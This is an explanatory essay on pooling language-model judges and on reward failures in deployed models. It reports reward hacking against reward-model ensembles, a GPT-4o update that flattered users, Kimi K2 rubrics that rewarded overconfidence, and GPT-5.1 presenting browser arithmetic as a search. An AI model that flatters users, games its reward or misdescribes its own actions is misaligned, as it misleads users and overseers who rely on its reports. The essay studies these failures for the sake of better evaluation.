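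That lead is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers accepted the label used to generate a product's data without checking it whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of products. The panel was therefore always scored as correct on those products. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 12, and the researchers' estimate of the remaining error implies that the panel's true accuracy is about two points lower than reported. Correcting the labels would lower the best judge's score by at most the same amount, and probably by less, because that judge may have disagreed with the majority on some of the mislabelled products.

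A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than any of its members. A panel worth 2.6 votes provides more information than one judge, and majority voting can use that information when the members are similarly accurate. But if one judge is much better than the others, as on SNLI, they often outvote it when it is right.

Choosing judges that complement one another also helps. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, but they made the panels more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The researchers chose and evaluated the panels on the same items, which tends to exaggerate such gains. Still, a hospital might do better to add a weaker judge that assesses plans differently than to add another leading model.

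### Asking a judge to be a night nurse

Another way to diversify a panel is to give its members roles. A judge told to read as a night nurse may notice new considerations, or may only express the same ones differently.

Roles can change scores. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models rated explanations of AI systems' outputs while playing roles such as end user and data scientist. The role accounted for about 71% of the variation in ratings of simplicity and 60% for clarity, but only 7% for faithfulness and 4% for transparency. This is partly reasonable, since an explanation that is simple to a data scientist may baffle a customer, while its faithfulness to the system doesn't depend on who is reading. But the results suggest that roles mostly change a judge's ratings of readability and have less effect on its ratings of substance.

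A changed verdict doesn't show that a judge considered something new. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), giving models different roles changed their judgments of whether search results were relevant. The size and direction of the change depended on the model and the dataset as well as the role.

Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, came closer to counting considerations. They created 32 judges with different personalities, ages and levels of expertise. Each judge held conversations with a chatbot, scored it and recorded its problems and strengths. In one example, a chatbot gave generic advice about a failed login. The judge playing a chief technology officer scored the advice 0.4 because it ignored an error code the judge had mentioned. The judge playing a student scored it 0.8 but wanted more explanation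 of the cause.

To separate new findings from new wording, Jung and Na grouped comments with similar meanings, which eliminated about 75% of the comments from the full panel. The number of distinct findings from *N* judges was then close to

$$7.8\,N^{0.69}$$

One judge yields about 8 findings, and a panel of 32 yields about 85. Each doubling of the panel raised the total by about 61%. The scores settled roughly twice as fast as the findings, so a panel may still be finding new problems after its average score has stopped changing.

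But 32 identical judges without roles produced a curve of the same shape, so much of the growth seems to come from holding more conversations, each of which can reveal something different about the chatbot. In a separate experiment, roles increased the number of findings per conversation by 47%. This suggests that roles do more than change the wording, but it doesn't show how many of the extra findings would have been new to the whole panel.

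The benefit may be smaller when every judge reads the same hospital plan, because another reading provides no new evidence. A role might help more when the judge can ask questions. For example, a judge playing a night nurse could ask who covers the ward at three in the morning, even if the plan leaves that out.

Giving one model several roles probably also diversifies a panel less than using several models does. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, the average error correlation was 0.53 between different prompts for models of one family and 0.34 between families. Three families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. The study's prompts varied mainly in format and instructions, though, so stakeholder roles might produce more variety.

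The system in *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) has a model choose the roles. For a tool that decides whether a patient needs surgery, it names stakeholders such as doctors and patients, assesses the risks from each viewpoint and explains where the viewpoints conflict. Reporting the conflicts is useful because an average score would hide them. But the list of roles, like a list of affected parties, can be incomplete. If the model leaves out night nurses, for example, no judge will represent them.

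### What happens to a minority after one debate

In principle, a judge that notices something the others missed could use debate to persuade them. But human groups often fail to use information that only one member has, and panels of models also seem to lose minority views quickly.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven companies whether programs were correct. The judges first voted separately. In each of three later rounds, they saw one another's verdicts and short extracts from their reasons, then voted again. On the 291 programs with usable votes in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. When judges changed their verdicts, they moved towards the majority 96.3% of the time.

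Before the debate, at least one judge dissented in about two-thirds of the cases the panel got wrong. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous, so a developer who used disagreement to decide which programs a person should check would have had no warning of the remaining errors.

Most of this change had little to do with persuasion. Asking each judge to reconsider without seeing any other votes produced 79.6% of the increase in unanimity. Showing the other judges' verdicts without their reasons produced 91.5%. Even random verdicts with made-up reasons produced 69%. The full debate raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points more than showing the verdicts alone.

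Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600 programs because at least one judge's answer was unreadable. Judges had initially disagreed more about those programs, so debate might work differently on harder cases. The judges were also assessing code, where they can't introduce a new stakeholder. A judge assigned the night nurse's perspective might persuade the others more often by pointing to a specific line in the rota, but a developer should save each judge's verdict before any discussion in case this fails.

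After a panel debates, it is hard to tell when the minority is right. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) tested when to overturn the majority. Shu reports that a language model that read the whole debate was right in only 42.7% of the cases it overturned, and it lowered overall accuracy by 1.37 points. A more cautious method, trained for this task, was right in 81.2% of the cases where it overturned the majority.

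### Averaging scores or taking the lowest

None of the experiments on panels so far involved training a model against the panel. The earliest evidence on such training comes from ensembles of reward models, the trained predictors of people's preferences that developers used before prompted judges became common.

The pooling rule matters because optimization favors answers that the panel overrates. Suppose five reward models score two hospital plans. All five give a sound plan 8. Four give a bad plan 4, but the fifth mistakenly gives it 30. The bad plan has the higher average score, 9.2 to 8, but the lower minimum score, 4 to 8. A policy can exploit the average with a plan that just one model greatly overrates, but exploiting the minimum requires a plan that all five overrate.

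Since taking the lowest score also lets one mistaken judge defeat a good plan, a compromise is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average:

$$R=\bar f-\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the score from model *i*, *f̄* is the average of the *m* scores, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, the bad plan's reward falls from 9.2 to about −1.6, while the sound plan's stays at 8.

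Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained ensembles of reward models that differed only in their random starting points, and used a much larger reward model in place of people's true preferences. When they picked the best of many answers, strong optimization lowered true quality, but using the lowest score or the penalty almost eliminated this decline. In reinforcement learning, both rules reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the initial policy prevented it.

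That setup tests for errors that differ between the reward models. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, and that ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Some forms of reward hacking persisted even with separate pretraining, because every member made similar errors. Taking the lowest of five scores does not help when all five are too high for the same reason, and no method of combining scores can account for something that every judge ignores.

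These results are from 2023, and the reward models were much smaller than today's judges. But the ensembles failed for the same reason that Kohli found in newer models, so a panel of current judges would probably still be open to exploits that its members share.

### A vote, a veto and the cost of false alarms

Panels often contain a judge who is right but is outvoted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. The last figure overstates what the panel knew, since some of the right answers may have been luck. If a question has four options, 15 random guesses will include the right answer 98.7% of the time. Even so, a majority vote discards most of what a well-informed minority could contribute.

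A veto gives one dissenting judge much more influence. Suppose nine judges read hospital plans, and each has a 20% chance of noticing that a harsh plan overworks the night staff. Each also has a 5% chance of objecting to a good plan by mistake. If they judge independently, the results depend on how many objections it takes to reject a plan:

| Objections needed | Harsh plans rejected | Good plans rejected |
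|---|---|---|
| 1 (a veto) | 86.6% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 56.4% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 (a majority) | 2.0% | under 0.01% |

A majority vote is almost useless here, because most of the judges are unlikely to notice the problem. If one objection is enough to reject a plan, the panel rejects most of the harsh plans, but also more than a third of the good ones. Requiring two objections avoids most of these mistaken rejections and still rejects more than half of the harsh plans.

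A veto is less effective when the judges' errors are correlated. If the judges always notice the night shift together or not at all, a veto rejects only 20% of harsh plans, the same as one judge. If their false alarms also coincided, the false alarm rate would fall to 5%. Real panels are probably between independence and complete correlation, so a developer would need to measure both rates on plans with known faults.

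In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested panels of language-model judges on database queries written by language models. Any judge could veto a query, so a panel accepted only those that every judge called correct. Some judges working alone accepted more than 60% of the wrong queries. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer, but they also rejected more correct queries, since each extra judge could wrongly veto one. Results also depended on which models were on the panel. Ullah and Serwadda didn't test majority voting for comparison.

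A false alarm does less harm when there are many plans to choose from. If the policy can write a thousand hospital plans with little compute, losing a third of the good ones matters little, as long as the rejected plans aren't the best. If the hospital has only three, one mistaken objection could rule out the best plan.

A developer can reduce this problem by collecting every judge's objections, removing duplicates and checking each one against the evidence before rejecting the plan. Checking an objection is often easier than deciding which of two plans is better overall. If only one of nine judges says that just four nurses work at night, anyone with the rota can check the claim.

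Such a check achieved little in Shu's experiment, where it counted as only one of seven votes. It ran each program on a fifth of the available tests, and the result replaced one judge's vote. This could change the majority only when the judges were split four to three. Before the debate, it changed the panel's verdict in 8 of 2,037 trials, correctly each time, and after the debate it never did. A program that fails any of these tests also fails the full set, so in this case a developer could have rejected every program that failed a test without rejecting any correct ones.

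Objections to a hospital plan are rarely as clear-cut as a failed test. Unchecked false alarms also do more harm in training than in choosing among finished plans, because the policy learns from them. If one judge objects whenever a plan doesn't mention staff well-being, a policy trained under a veto will learn to mention it in every plan, whether or not the rota protects it.

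## What happened in deployed systems

Companies that release models train them on many rewards at once, and they rarely publish those rewards or report what happens when one is left out. Their accounts of what went wrong are therefore weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but they describe full-scale training and problems that users encountered.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. The next day, it began to restore the previous version of the model.

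In the first of two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning. When choosing them, the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the use of memory and more recent data.

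Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal takes 2 points off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 3. If feedback has 20% of the weight, flattery lowers the total score by 1 point. If feedback has 50%, flattery raises the score by half a point, even though the primary signal still takes off 2 points. Adding a signal can therefore remove protection the existing ones provided, much as rewarding completeness harmed concision in the earlier example. The feedback came from people rather than a language-model judge, but the arithmetic is the same for any source of scores.

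OpenAI then checked the update in several ways:

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour felt slightly off |
| A launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up would tend to do well. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

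OpenAI's launch tests left out sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and the primary reward had restrained it. Expert testers gave OpenAI another chance to notice the problem, but the company overruled them because users in the trial had responded well.

Some testers were concerned mainly about a change in the model's tone and style, and none reported flattery as such. Such a vague complaint is hard to check. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy by giving the model a hundred bad plans and counting how many it praised. The lack of such a test seems a more basic failure than the decision to launch, because it left the testers with only an impression to set against favourable figures. Still, OpenAI could have delayed the launch to find out what they had noticed, and it now says its decision was wrong.

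Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planning an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. This commitment could do more than the sycophancy tests to catch problems nobody has listed, because it gives a tester with an unexplained objection something closer to a veto, while the tests add only one more problem to check for.

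### Kimi K2's rules for judging itself

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, wrote rules against flattery into the training reward. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes how the model judged its own answers on tasks without a checkable result, such as creative writing. The model wrote several answers to a prompt and compared them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Moonshot kept updating the judge with results from tasks that do have checkable answers, hoping to improve its judgement on tasks that don't.

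The set included three core rubrics. The first covered clarity and relevance, which included leaving out unnecessary detail. The second covered natural and engaging conversation. The third covered objective tone, which meant avoiding flattery and comments on the conversation itself.

Moonshot added two prescriptive rubrics to stop reward hacking. An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer. Compliments and self-praise are ways to impress a judge without improving the content. Self-praise was also one of the biases that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted in CHERRL.

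Moonshot concedes that these rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. It says the prescriptive rules discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the rubrics reward a single decisive answer. The published wording of the two prescriptive rules does not mention hedging, so the judge may have applied them more broadly than written, or Moonshot may have used a fuller version in training.

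If a hospital manager asked such a model how many nurses a ward needs at night, "six" might score higher than "probably six, but more if several patients are very ill", even though the second answer is more useful. The rubrics penalize its caution rather than just ignoring it. A rule written to stop one way of pleasing the judge has increased the reward for another, sounding certain.

Some rules of this kind can still be useful, since penalties for padding and false statements helped in controlled experiments. Moonshot also used safeguards outside these rubrics. A separate judge checked whether the supplied material supported each factual sentence, which should catch some unfounded claims but not an overconfident recommendation. To limit padding, Moonshot set a maximum length for each type of task, then cut off and penalized answers that exceeded it. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this kind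 of constraint where measurement is poor.

Moonshot describes the overconfidence as a potential side effect and does not report how often it occurs. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a public site where people choose between answers without knowing which models wrote them. That suggests the training worked well in general, but voters who prefer confident answers would also favour an overconfident model.

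### Goblins, short answers and clumsy prose

The most thorough investigation of an unmeasured quality concerns a fairly harmless one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, but no test score fell. OpenAI examined the model's verbal habits because users complained that it was overfamiliar, and checked for goblins because a safety researcher had noticed a few.

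Months later, when the habit had grown, OpenAI compared training answers that contained these words with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward that stood out was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and in 76.2% of the datasets it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, mentions of goblins also increased in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with them. OpenAI believes that later training spread the habit further because it reused answers that models had written.

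This reward favoured mentions of creatures by accident, whereas the rewards in CHERRL favoured particular words by design. Nobody measured the repetition. One goblin in one answer can be charming, so a judge that reads each answer separately is unlikely to penalise it. A rubric for single answers could ban the word, but it can't detect that a model has used the same joke in thousands of conversations.

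Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a simpler gap in testing. In April 2026, after several weeks of internal tests showed no decline, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. While investigating users' complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. The case didn't involve training, so it isn't evidence about what policies learn to exploit, but it does show that weeks of testing can miss a loss that a broader set of tests reveals.

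Sometimes a developer knows roughly what it is neglecting. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the writing in GPT-5.2, "I think we just screwed that up." According to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*, he explained that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Writing therefore resembles the neglected task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but this doesn't show that OpenAI had no grader for it. In March, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced improvements to tone, relevance and conversational flow in response to user feedback, and acknowledged that benchmarks don't always reveal such problems.

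### Problems that users can't see

Users played a large part in exposing the problems, often after launch tests had found nothing wrong. The published cases are therefore biased towards faults that users can see, such as flattery, odd mentions of goblins or clumsy paragraphs. But if a model helps a manager write a rota that exhausts the night nurses, the manager may well give the response a thumbs-up, and the nurses have no way to rate it.

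The cases therefore can't show how often training harms something that nobody measures. Developers also have little reason to write about a criterion that worked, so the failures that rubrics prevented mostly go unreported.

It is just as hard to tell what would have happened under a different reward. Without its prescriptive rubrics, Kimi K2 might have flattered users more and sounded just as certain. OpenAI traced the goblins to a particular reward by comparing answers, but its explanation of the GPT-4o update doesn't include training runs that leave out one change at a time, so the thumbs-up reward is a plausible cause whose effect hasn't been isolated.

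### Catching problems before release

Developers catch some declines before release. Before releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic tested the models and found that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of its own chat product, and said it was working on the training for future models. The new prompt doesn't protect people who use the models through products with different instructions. A decline like this can also have many causes, so it doesn't prove that the training reward left something out.

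Developers don't always fix the problems they find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model in July, describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model answered confidently when it was unsure. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor but made up facts slightly more often, so a single accuracy score would have shown only the improvement. The overconfidence resembles the side effect that Moonshot described, though it could easily have a different cause.

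Experience with one failure can help people recognize it again. OpenAI's staff noticed the mentions of goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's programming tool. The model's training had started before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures. In ChatGPT, the creatures still came up more often with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4.

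Finding a problem that nobody has named is harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last response and had a new model write a replacement. An automated audit then searched the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Unlike a fixed set of tests, this method uses conversations from ordinary use and doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand what might go wrong.

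The audit found that GPT-5.1 used a web browser to do arithmetic and presented this as a search, a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking. This was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI found in about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. But OpenAI ran the GPT-5.1 simulation after releasing the model, so the result shows only that the audit would have caught the problem before release.

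Rare failures can still go undetected. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The audit may also miss the same things the training judge misses. Because the simulation replaces only one response per conversation, it could show that a model flatters people, but not what happens to someone who asks it for advice every day for a month.
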